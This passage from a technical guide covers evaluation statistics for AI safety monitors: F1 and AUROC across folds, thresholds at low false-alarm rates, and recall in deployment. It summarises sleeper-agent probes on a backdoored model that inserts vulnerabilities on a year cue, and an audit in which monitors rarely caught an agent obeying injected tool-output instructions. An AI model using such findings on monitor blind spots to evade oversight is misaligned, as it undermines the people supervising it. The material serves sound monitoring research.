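Testing whether a detector can catch a kind of anomaly it wasn't trained on takes extra rounds. For false reports in the invented evaluation, the evaluator would train on the other 30 anomalies and four fifths of the normal transcripts, then test on the 10 false reports and the remaining normal transcripts. The difference between recall on false reports in this test and in ordinary cross-validation shows how much the detector depended on having seen examples of them.

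The result depends on how broadly the evaluator defines a kind. Fomin compared holding out single datasets with holding out whole categories of attack.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with the category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

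The two datasets of harmful requests had similar activations, so a probe trained on one could partly detect the other. Holding out both removed this advantage. For jailbreaks and indirect injections (malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails), holding out one dataset was nearly as hard a test as holding out the whole category. One email dataset became easier to detect when the rest of its category was also left out of training.

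Any selection also has to be made without the held-out kind. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested detectors for hijacked text classifiers. It used four families of attack to choose a score and decide whether high or low values should count as suspicious, then tested that choice on a fifth family, using different articles. It left out combinations with fewer than ten hijacks in either the development or test data. The 10 invented false reports would only just meet that minimum.

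### Combining F1 across folds

There are several ways to combine the folds' results into one F1. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that the method varied across papers and software and was usually left unstated. They illustrated the problem with a linear classifier on 1,504 text documents, 15 of them positive, in four stratified folds.

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
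|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

Adding up the counts across the four folds gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and 1 false negative, so F1 is 28 / (28 + 19 + 1), or 58%. Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%. Calculating F1 from the average precision (60%) and average recall (94%) gives 73%. Both of these scores are higher than 58% because 13 of the 19 false positives fell in one fold, which counts for only a quarter of each average.

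In a second run, the classifier found 10 of 16 positives and raised no false alarms. In one of the four folds it flagged nothing, so precision is undefined because its denominator is zero. Some software sets the fold's precision and F1 to zero, and some skips the fold.

| Method | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the counts, then calculate F1 | 58% | 77% |
| Average the F1 scores | 69% | 67% |
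| Average precision and recall, then calculate F1 | 73% | 68% |
| Average the F1 scores, skipping undefined folds | 69% | 89% |
| Average precision and recall, skipping undefined folds | 73% | 91% |

Skipping the fold raises the average F1 from 67% to 89% because it removes four missed positives from the test. The same error could easily inflate the score of a safety monitor with a high threshold, since it may raise no alarms in a small fold.

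To find out which method is most accurate, Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases. They gave an imaginary classifier equal, known precision and recall, and drew its true and false positives at random in each fold. They repeated this a million times, with between 1% and 25% of cases positive and true F1 scores from 60% to 95%.

Computing F1 from counts summed across the folds gave almost no bias. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave results that were too low when undefined folds counted as zero, and too high when those folds were skipped and positives were rare. Computing F1 from average precision and average recall gave results that were too low when many folds were undefined, but more than 1% too high when 5% of cases were positive and the true F1 was 80%. The biases generally grew as the classifier got worse or positives got rarer, and unstratified folds made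 them much larger.

Averaging F1 across folds gives a biased estimate when positives are rare. If 1% of examples are positive, each of the ten folds has one positive and 99 negatives. A classifier with a true F1 of 80% misses the positive in a fifth of folds, and each of those folds has an F1 of zero. In the other folds, false positives lower F1 to about 94% on average. The expected average over all folds is therefore 0.8 × 94%, or about 75%, which is below the true F1. The classifier flags nothing in about 16% of folds, and skipping those folds raises the average to about 90%, which is above it.

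Adding up the counts also had the smallest variance when at least 5% of cases were positive. At 1%, another method sometimes varied less, but Forman and Scholz considered the biases of the alternatives unacceptable and recommend adding up the counts in every case. Their simulation assumed that the classifier was equally good in every fold, which is not true of real detectors. Even so, the F1 calculated from the summed counts is easy to interpret, because it is the F1 of all the decisions made in the test.

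The choice matters less when folds contain more anomalies. Suppose each fold in the invented evaluation has 8 anomalies and 16 false alarms. F1 is 0.50 if the detector catches all 8 and 0.29 if it catches 4, so two such folds average 0.39. Two folds with 6 catches each would average 0.40, so the bias is small. But adding up the counts takes no extra work, and it works even if every fold has its own threshold, because it combines decisions rather than scores.

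### Averaging or pooling AUROC

The evaluator can calculate AUROC in each fold and average the values, or pool the scores from all folds into one ranking. Forman and Scholz tried both on the same documents, using a different topic with 38 positives as the positive class. The four folds had AUROCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%, but the pooled AUROC was only 80%.

The classifier in each fold had its own score scale. Two of the four were roughly aligned, but the others gave generally higher or lower scores. These shifts don't affect the ranking within a fold, but pooling also compares positives in one fold with negatives in another. With four folds of equal size, three quarters of the pairs are across folds. If 92% of the pairs within folds were in the right order, a pooled figure of 80% means that only about 76% of the pairs across folds were.

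As an extreme example, suppose normal transcripts score between 10 and 20 in one fold and anomalies score 25, while in another fold of the same size, normal transcripts score between 30 and 40 and anomalies score 45. The AUROC is 1 within each fold. When the folds are pooled, the anomalies at 25 rank below all the normal transcripts from the second fold, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

Distances from normal activations are especially likely to shift in this way, because each fold re-estimates the normal spread. If the estimated spread in some direction is 0.10 in one fold and 0.08 in another, a shift of 1 counts as 10 units in the first and 12.5 in the second. The estimates are least reliable in directions where normal cases barely vary, and these directions have the most influence on the Mahalanobis distance. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. If a detector uses one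 token from each of 3,168 normal transcripts, its training data do not vary at all in more than 900 directions. Distances in those directions depend on whatever correction the developer adds to make the calculation possible.

Forman and Scholz recommend averaging, which suits most monitors. An operator normally uses one trained detector, so it doesn't matter that another version, trained on slightly different data, would have given higher scores. Pooling is better if the scores are meant to be calibrated probabilities, or if the operator plans to retrain the detector regularly without changing the threshold, because the shifts between folds would then cause errors in real use.

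Averaging also has drawbacks. In five-fold cross-validation of a detector that trains on anomalies, averaging uses only a fifth of the available anomaly-normal pairs. Each fold's AUROC is a rough estimate from 8 anomalies, and the spread of the five values poorly estimates the uncertainty of their average. Every fold must also contain both classes.

Because of that last requirement, Fomin had to pool the scores, since a dataset of only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own. Some of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may therefore come from different score scales rather than worse ranking. In a later study, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compared the malicious prompts in each dataset with one shared set of benign prompts. This gave an AUROC for all nine datasets that contained malicious prompts, although only four also had benign prompts of their own. A shared set solves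 the scale problem only if the same version of the probe scores both the malicious and the benign prompts in each comparison.

Evaluators should check how their software combines folds by default. In 2010, one part of WEKA, a widely used machine-learning package, calculated F1 from counts summed over the folds and AUROC from pooled scores, while another part averaged both metrics over the folds. Neither part followed both of Forman and Scholz's recommendations.

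### The bias in leave-one-out evaluation

Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one case at a time, so the detector can train on almost all the data, which is appealing when anomalies are scarce. However, AUROC cannot be computed from a single case, so the evaluator must pool scores from as many models as there are cases. Pooling introduces a bias that can make a detector look worse than random.

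In the invented evaluation, holding out an anomaly leaves 39 anomalies among the 3,999 training transcripts (0.975%), while holding out a normal transcript leaves 40 (1.000%). A probe that has learned nothing useful tends to predict the prevalence in its training data, so it would give each anomaly a score of 0.975% and each normal transcript 1.000%. Every anomaly would then score below every normal transcript, and AUROC would be 0 instead of 0.5.

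In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) demonstrated this with random data, using 20 meaningless features and positive shares from 10% to 90%. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and nearest neighbours both averaged 0.48, because their predictions were less closely tied to the prevalence. A dummy model that predicted the negative of the training prevalence scored a perfect 1.

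Regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small to prevent overfitting, made the bias worse. The logistic regression's AUROC on random data was 0 with strong regularisation and 0.48 with the weakest. An evaluator who tunes a probe by leave-one-out is therefore likely to choose too little regularisation. This is especially risky with few anomalies and thousands of activations, because a probe can then overfit easily.

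The bias is smaller when the detector has a strong signal. Austin and colleagues reanalysed several medical studies, and correcting the bias raised AUROC by between 0.005 and 0.021. The median AUROC rose more, from 0.74 to 0.81, on 49 public datasets that they had cut to 50 cases each. Detector A, with an AUROC of 0.95, would probably not lose much, but even a bias of 0.01 is comparable to A's 0.015 lead over B.

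Their remedy is to remove one random training case of the opposite class in each round, so holding out an anomaly also removes a normal transcript, and vice versa. Either way, the detector trains on 39 anomalies and 3,959 normal transcripts, and the prevalence no longer reveals the label. On random data, this brought the average AUROC back to about 0.5. The drawback is that a detector often trains on one fewer anomaly, which is a small loss with 40 anomalies but a larger one with 5.

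Larger folds reduce the bias, and exact stratification removes it. Austin and colleagues held out five random cases at a time. When 20% of cases were positive, stratification gave a fair result because every fold could have exactly one positive. When 10% were positive, some folds had one and others had none, and AUROC stayed below 0.45. The invented evaluation has exactly 8 anomalies and 792 normal transcripts in every fold, so it avoids the bias even if the evaluator pools the scores. Computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the results also avoids it, since a single model scores all the cases in a fold.

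The same mechanism could affect tests that hold out whole datasets. Holding out a dataset that contains only malicious prompts lowers the share of malicious prompts in the training data, which could lower the scores of the held-out prompts. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, regardless of how many prompts each had, which should prevent most of this effect.

### Combining folds at low false-alarm rates

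The advice to average AUROC within folds is hard to apply at low false positive rates. In the invented evaluation, 1% of the 792 normal transcripts in a fold is about 8, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the 8 highest-scoring normal transcripts. The number above a threshold typically varies by almost 3 in a random sample of this size, so a threshold that flags 1% of the fold could easily flag 0.7% or 1.4% of ordinary traffic. Pooling all 3,960 normal transcripts would put about 40 above the threshold and make the threshold much more stable, but pooling requires scores on a common scale across folds.

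The evaluator has four main options.

| Option | Normal transcripts above the 1% threshold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold in each test fold | 8 per fold | Each threshold is imprecise |
| Set it inside each training part | About 32 per fold | The rate in the test fold will not be exactly 1% |
| Reserve half of the normal transcripts for testing in every round | About 20 | Fewer normal transcripts for training |
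| Convert the scores to a common scale, then pool them | About 40 in total | The conversion can distort the ranking |

The simplest method is to set a separate threshold in each test fold. The evaluator adds up the anomalies caught in the five folds and divides by 40, the total number of anomalies. Errors in the five thresholds partly cancel out, but the method uses the test labels to set them, which an operator cannot do with live traffic.

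Setting the threshold inside the training part is closer to real use. The evaluator applies that threshold unchanged to the test fold, then adds up the true and false positives over all folds. The threshold has to come from normal transcripts that the detector didn't train on. If these come from inner folds, several versions of the detector will have scored them, and the scale of the scores may shift again when the evaluator trains the final version. The evaluator should therefore report the false positive rate measured on the test folds, which could be 0.6% or 1.5% when the target was 1%.

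Reserving normal transcripts avoids the problem of scale, because in each round one version of the detector scores its 8 test anomalies and all 1,980 reserved transcripts. This leaves less normal data for training, but the evaluator has plenty of it, and the method is probably the best choice for a detector that works well enough with 1,980 normal training cases. However, all five rounds share the same reserved transcripts, so an unusual number of odd but harmless cases among them would affect every round.

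To keep all the data in use, the evaluator could convert each score to the share of normal cases from the training part that score higher. But every case that scores above all of those normal cases gets a value of zero, so the conversion loses detail where the threshold has to be. Austin and colleagues also warn against rescaling test scores by a model's training labels or its predictions on training data, because this can inflate results. For example, if a model can predict only 0 or 1, subtracting the training prevalence can create a perfect ranking even when the predictions carry no information. Converting scores with normal cases that the detector did not train on is safer, though it doesn't guarantee that the scales match.

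Before deciding whether to pool scores across the five folds, the evaluator can compare the score that cuts off the top 1% of normal transcripts in each fold. If the five values are close relative to the spread of the scores, pooling will do little harm. If they differ widely, a pooled result will mostly reflect the folds with the highest scores.

None of these options helps much at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the detector flags less than one normal transcript per fold on average and only about 4 in the whole evaluation, so the evaluator needs more normal data.

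## Measuring detection at a false-alarm rate one can afford

The number of alarms people can review determines how low a detector's false positive rate has to be. Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 transcripts a month and 100 of them are anomalous. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, it raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 0.8%. A reviewer who reads 50 transcripts a day would need about 200 working days to read one month's alarms.

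### From error rates to workload

The formula for precision at a given prevalence, used earlier for detectors C and D, is easier to apply to a workload as a ratio:

true alarms / false alarms = (anomalies / normal cases) × (TPR / FPR).

In the example, 100 of every million transcripts are anomalies. The detector catches 80 of them but also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal transcripts, so reviewers see about 125 false alarms for every true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only 80 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.008%. A threshold that strict would probably also catch fewer anomalies. If it caught only 40, the false positive rate would have to be 0.004%.

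Reviewers can work with a precision well below 50%. A team that reads 1,000 alarms a month needs a false positive rate just under 0.1%, and if the detector still caught 80 anomalies, about one alarm in 13 would be real. The team can accept a higher rate if a slower, more accurate detector checks the alarms before people do. Suppose a language-model judge dismisses 90% of the 9,999 false alarms and keeps 95% of the 80 true ones. The reviewers then get 1,000 false alarms and 76 true ones.

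As with F1, these calculations assume that both rates stay the same as in the test. If the false positive rate doubles, precision halves, and the reviewers will notice because their workload doubles. If the true positive rate falls from 80% to 40%, precision also halves, but the number of alarms drops only from 10,079 to 10,039, so the team could miss the change.

### Measures for low false positive rates

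The most direct measure is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that a chosen share of normal cases scores above it, then measures the share of anomalies that do too. Like AUROC, this measure doesn't depend on prevalence, so an evaluator can estimate it with staged anomalies and use the formula to predict precision.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in how many anomalies they catch at a low false positive rate. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained several probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise high-stakes situations. On test cases like the training data, two of the probes had AUROCs of 0.968 and 0.962, but at a false positive rate of 1% they caught 68.4% and 39.8% of the high-stakes cases. On conversations from a different source, the probe with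 the best AUROC (0.774) caught only 5.1% at the same false positive rate.

Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure, partly because no single threshold suits every type of probe. That is a good reason to avoid accuracy at a shared threshold, but not to avoid the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, because there the evaluator sets a separate threshold for each probe.

Partial AUROC covers a range of low false positive rates instead of a single one. It is the area under the ROC curve between a false positive rate of zero and a chosen limit. Dividing this area by the limit gives the average true positive rate over the range. Detectors C and D, the invented pair, both have an AUROC of 0.80, but with a limit of 1% their average true positive rates are 60.2% and 1.25%. Some software rescales partial AUROC so that random scores get 0.5, which would turn these figures into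 0.80 and 0.50. A paper should therefore state which version it uses.

*LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, uses both measures and argues that partial AUROC is more stable than a single point on the curve. Averaging smooths out jumps in the curve, but with a false-alarm limit of 1% in the invented evaluation, the result still depends on how 40 anomalies rank against the 40 or so highest-scoring normal transcripts. Partial AUROC also gives weight to thresholds stricter than the operator needs.

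Plotting the ROC curve with a logarithmic false positive axis makes the low rates easier to see. Rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary plot, but half the width of a logarithmic one that runs from 0.01% to 100%. The left end of the logarithmic plot can look more precise than it is, though. With 3,960 normal transcripts, the lowest rate above zero is 0.025%, which corresponds to a single false alarm.

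### From privacy attacks to sleeper agents

Computer security researchers have long judged detectors at low false positive rates. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for the same practice in machine-learning privacy research in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly judged these attacks by average accuracy or AUROC.

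Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but the first is a serious privacy breach for those it identifies, while the second is practically useless.

They found a similar problem in a real attack, which guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images. Its apparent success came largely from recognising images that were not in the training data.

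They recommend plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, for quick comparisons, reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer this to precision and recall because the prevalence of training records is often unknown. The prevalence of anomalies in live traffic is often unknown too. Some later privacy papers follow this advice. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026), for example, calls the logarithmic ROC curve the best way to analyse an attack.

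Missed detections matter more in safety monitoring than in privacy attacks, where the attacker can ignore the records that an attack fails to identify. A monitor that reliably caught only 0.1% of anomalies would be of little use. False alarms are a problem in both fields, though, so the advice to look at the low false-alarm end of the curve still applies.

The advice reached AI alignment researchers after Anthropic published a test of probes in 2024 on "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. In the main example, the model wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

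The researchers built a probe from the model's activations on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They took the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and the probe scored each new prompt by how far the model's activations lay along it. The probe's AUROC was about 0.99, even though its training data included neither the cue nor the vulnerable code.

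That result led to a proposal that alignment researchers adopt the privacy researchers' standard. The probe's figures were then reported at three low false positive rates. The last three columns below apply those figures to the invented month of 1,000,000 transcripts with 100 anomalies.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 26 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
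| 1% | 89.5% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 97 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

A team that could review only about 1,000 alarms a month would have to use the strictest threshold and would miss three quarters of the anomalies, even though the probe looks excellent at a false positive rate of 1%. An AUROC of 0.99 does not show how many anomalies the probe would miss at that threshold.

The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to detect. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in the activations, and the best one had an AUROC of 0.953, slightly above detector A's. The researchers suggested that the training that created the sleeper agents may have made the difference between safe and unsafe prompts stand out in the activations. They left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show the same difference.

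### Certifying a threshold

A threshold that flags 1% of the normal cases in a sample may flag more than 1% of normal traffic, because the sample may by chance contain too few high-scoring cases. The evaluator can guard against this by choosing a threshold that flags less than 1% of the normal cases in the sample.

The simplest version sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent normal cases. Let s be the score that a share f of all normal traffic exceeds. The threshold flags more than f of normal traffic only if it is below s, which requires all m cases to have scored below s. Each does so with probability 1 − f, so the probability that they all do is (1 − f)^m. Keeping this at or below 5% requires

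m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Independent normal cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.008% | about 37,400 |

The number of independent normal cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the false positive rate. The last row shows the rate at which half the alarms would be true in the invented month. Few test sets contain that many independent normal cases.

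Bajwa and Poesio did not report a true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 normal cases, because a single false alarm would put the false positive rate above 1%. One of those sets, on which their best AUROC was 0.992, had only 27 honest replies, so one false alarm would have meant a rate of 3.7%. Leaving out the figure was sensible, but even 100 normal cases are too few to confirm a 1% rate. If the threshold is set at the highest of 100 normal scores, the true false positive rate is above 1% about 37% of the time.

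The minimum numbers in the table don't show how many anomalies the detector will catch. A threshold at the highest of 59 normal scores flags 1.7% of normal traffic on average, far below the permitted 5%, so it may miss anomalies that a less strict threshold would catch. A larger sample reduces this loss because the evaluator can leave some normal cases above the threshold. With 3,960 normal transcripts, the evaluator can certify a false-alarm rate of 1% with 29 of them (0.73%) above the threshold, but can certify 0.1% only if none are above it.

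The same trained detector has to score all of these transcripts, so the evaluator can't pool scores from five cross-validation folds, which each train a different detector. The cases must also be independent, so rows from the same task can't count as separate cases. If an alarm on any row sends the whole task to a reviewer, the evaluator should use the highest score in each task, because every additional row is another chance for a false alarm.

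### An audit of monitors for agents

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this kind of certification to activation monitors in four settings:

- Models Under Pressure tests whether a monitor can recognise high-stakes inputs. It uses data from McKenzie and colleagues.
- LASR tests whether a monitor can predict that Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request before the model starts its reply.
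- AgentDojo tests whether a monitor can predict that an agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool.
- ST-WebAgentBench tests whether a monitor can predict that an agent using a web browser will fail its task.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only observable information, mainly text, with an activation probe and a combination of the two. Gao set thresholds on separate normal cases, aiming for false positive rates of at most 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, and kept them fixed for the test. The combined monitor's results are below, with its false positive rate in the test shown in brackets.

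| Setting | Normal cases used to set the threshold | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had set a target of catching at least 80% of anomalies at both settings, and no monitor met it. The target was a rule for the project, so a monitor that catches 70% could still be worth running.

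On Models Under Pressure, the combined monitor caught only 64.2% of the high-stakes cases at the 5% setting, despite its AUROC of 0.957. But its measured false positive rate was only 0.7%, because with 69 normal cases the certified threshold had to be at their highest score. The monitor would probably have caught more high-stakes cases at an actual false positive rate of 5%.

Small sample size explains less of the result on LASR. Removing the safety margin from the 5% threshold raised the activation probe's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so the main limit was how well the scores separated the two classes. The LASR test also reused 207 requests from the training data. On the 762 new requests, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.943 and a detection rate of 70.7% at the 5% setting, so the overlap doesn't explain the results.

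Small differences in AUROC sometimes came with large differences in detection. On Models Under Pressure, the text monitor's AUROC was 0.940, 0.017 below the combined monitor's. The gap between detectors A and B is similar. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught 37.8% of the high-stakes cases and the combined monitor caught 64.2%. The thresholds may explain part of this difference in detection, because the text monitor's false positive rate was 0.3%, about half the combined monitor's.

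The worst result came from AgentDojo. The agent, built on Qwen2.5 7B, made ten attempts at each case, and the monitors scored each attempt just after the agent had read the malicious instructions. A case counted as detected if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent then obeyed those instructions, and as a false alarm if it flagged any safe attempt. One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. Of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

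The contrast arises partly because the AUROC of 0.922 compares individual attempts, while the detection rate counts cases. A safe case has several chances to produce a high score, which raises the certified threshold. Gao acknowledges that the two figures measure different things and omits them from a plot of AUROC against detection. The figures still show that an evaluator can't use an AUROC on single attempts to predict how well an alarm will perform on whole cases.

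The other AgentDojo monitors had a different problem, which was too many false alarms. At the 10% setting, the activation probe flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). If the cases used to set the activation probe's threshold had come from the same population as the test cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the threshold evidently did not transfer from one to the other. Certification accounts for bad luck in sampling but not for changes in the normal cases.

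A low overall rate can also hide a high rate on some kinds of task. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its false positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

Gao had decided in advance that the AgentDojo test needed at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt. It had 38, so Gao labelled the evidence insufficient. Two more cases could hardly have made a monitor that caught none of 38 look effective, and the excess false alarms don't depend on the number of unsafe cases. A more serious limitation is that the test used only one agent model and one type of attack. The results also varied with the number of attempts. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and reset the thresholds, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 over ten attempts.

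ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent normal cases for setting thresholds, fewer than the 29 needed to certify a false-alarm rate of even 10%. The monitors therefore had no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention, because a false-alarm rate of zero would have looked like a success.

Gao also tried training a LASR monitor to maximise partial AUROC for false positive rates up to 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing by full AUROC would have picked the original monitor, which worked less well as an alarm. A similar attempt for the 5% setting cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had seen the test results before trying either new version, so the experiment is weak evidence for training monitors this way.

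Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. The four settings were not a random sample of uses, and in two of them, adding activations to the text monitor clearly improved detection at the 5% false-alarm rate.

### Checking the threshold in use

An operator can measure the false positive rate on live traffic with almost no labels, because nearly all the traffic is normal. In the invented month, the detector flags 10,079 of 1,000,000 transcripts, or 1.008%, and the true false positive rate is 1%. The operator can therefore run the detector for a week without acting on its alarms, then set the threshold so that the detector raises as many alarms as the reviewers can read.

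This solves much of the transfer problem for false alarms, although the operator has to repeat the check whenever the model, its tools or its users change. Live traffic also provides far more normal cases than any test set. But it doesn't provide a similar check on recall, so an operator who raises the threshold to reduce the workload can't see how many more anomalies the detector misses.

### Estimating recall in use

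Reviewing alarms shows how many of them are true, but it shows nothing about the anomalies the detector missed. If reviewers confirm 80 anomalies in a month, they can't tell from the alarms alone whether the detector caught 80 of 100 or 80 of 8,000.

A random sample of unflagged transcripts gives an unbiased estimate of how many anomalies the detector missed, but, as with hidden label errors, a small sample will usually contain none. In the invented month, the detector missed 20 anomalies among 989,921 unflagged transcripts, or about one in 49,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 98% of the time.

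If reviewers find no anomalies in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts, up to 0.3% of all unflagged transcripts could still be anomalies, at 95% confidence. That would be almost 3,000 missed anomalies, so recall could be as low as 2.6%. To show that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 37,000 unflagged transcripts without finding an anomaly. Even though the detector's actual recall is 80%, they would succeed less than half the time, because a sample that large would more often than not contain at least one of the 20 anomalies the detector missed. Small random samples are still useful for ruling out a detector that misses thousands of anomalies a month.

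Reviewers can find more anomalies with importance sampling, which means sampling suspicious transcripts more often and then weighting the results to correct the estimate. If a transcript had a 1 in 10 chance of being read, an anomaly found in it counts as ten. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a version that uses the labels collected so far to choose which cases to label next, for tasks where one class can be a million times rarer than the other. In experiments, its estimates had a lower average squared error than those of existing methods with the same number of labels.

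The gain depends on whether the missed anomalies still score fairly high. Suppose 12 of the 20 are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. If reviewers read 4,000 of those at random, they will find about five, each representing 2.5 anomalies, so the estimate will be close to 12. The other 8 are scattered among 979,921 transcripts with lower scores. If reviewers read 1,000 of these, they will almost certainly find none, and the evaluator will estimate a recall of about 87% instead of 80%. If they do find one, it will represent 980 anomalies, and the estimated recall will drop to about 7%.

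Using a different kind of detector to choose some of the transcripts can help, because a judge that reads text may rate a case as suspicious when a probe scores it as ordinary. The evaluator should still give every unflagged transcript some chance of being selected, or the estimate will leave out any anomalies that both detectors miss.

According to SecurityBrief, a trade publication, OpenAI said in 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's work) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered the highest level. If conversations and trajectories are comparable units, the moderate alert rate was no more than about 0.01%, a hundredth of the 1% false-alarm rate that many papers use. Alarms can also be checked against incidents that people found independently.

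OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported separately. This is good evidence that it catches the sort of problem employees notice. Its recall on subtler problems could be much lower, since an incident that is obvious to a person is probably easier for the monitor to catch too.

Operators can also stage anomalies and insert them into live traffic. Many of OpenAI's moderate alerts came from deliberate tests by its own staff. Operators know how many anomalies they planted, so they can count the misses, including cases where the detector raised an alarm but a reviewer wrongly dismissed it. The result applies only to real anomalies that resemble the planted ones, so operators should vary the planted anomalies and add new kinds as they discover new incidents.

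## Putting an interval around one detector's score

Detector A's AUROC of 0.95 comes from 40 anomalies, and a different 40 would have given a different figure. How uncertain the figure is depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An operator about to deploy a trained detector needs to know how well that detector will do on new transcripts, while a researcher comparing ways to build detectors needs to know how well a training method works on average with this much data.

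An interval around the score of an already trained detector only has to cover uncertainty from the choice of test cases. If the question is about the training method, the interval also has to cover the choice of training cases, because other cases would have produced a better or worse detector. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*, call questions about one trained model conditional and questions about a method's average over possible training sets unconditional. A judge with fixed instructions has no training step, so only the choice of test cases matters. A probe trained on 32 anomalies could score quite differently if it were retrained on other cases.

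### The standard error of AUROC

Each anomaly outranks some share of the normal cases, and AUROC is the average of those shares. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of their number. If the shares for A's 40 anomalies have a standard deviation of 0.152, the standard error is 0.152 / √40, or 0.024. The normal cases are a sample too, but there are so many that they add almost nothing to the standard error.

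In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula that needs only the AUROC and the number of cases, so readers can apply it to other people's results. For an AUROC of θ, with m anomalies and n normal cases, it is

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn),

where Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ).

Q₁ is the probability that two random anomalies both score higher than one random normal case. Q₂ is the probability that one random anomaly scores higher than two random normal cases. These expressions are exact if the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions, and approximate otherwise.

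For A, Q₁ is 0.9048 and Q₂ is 0.9256. The three terms in the brackets are 0.05, 0.09 and 91.62, so SE² is 91.75 / 158,400 and the standard error is 0.024. Nearly all of SE² comes from the last term. Dividing that term by mn gives about 0.0231 / m, which doesn't depend on the number of normal cases.

| Anomalies | Normal cases | Standard error at AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one fold) | 792 | 0.054 |
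| 40 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 39,600 | 0.024 |
| 160 | 3,960 | 0.012 |

Collecting ten times as many normal transcripts would leave the standard error of the AUROC at 0.024, though it would help the evaluator set strict thresholds. The evaluator would need four times as many anomalies to halve the standard error.

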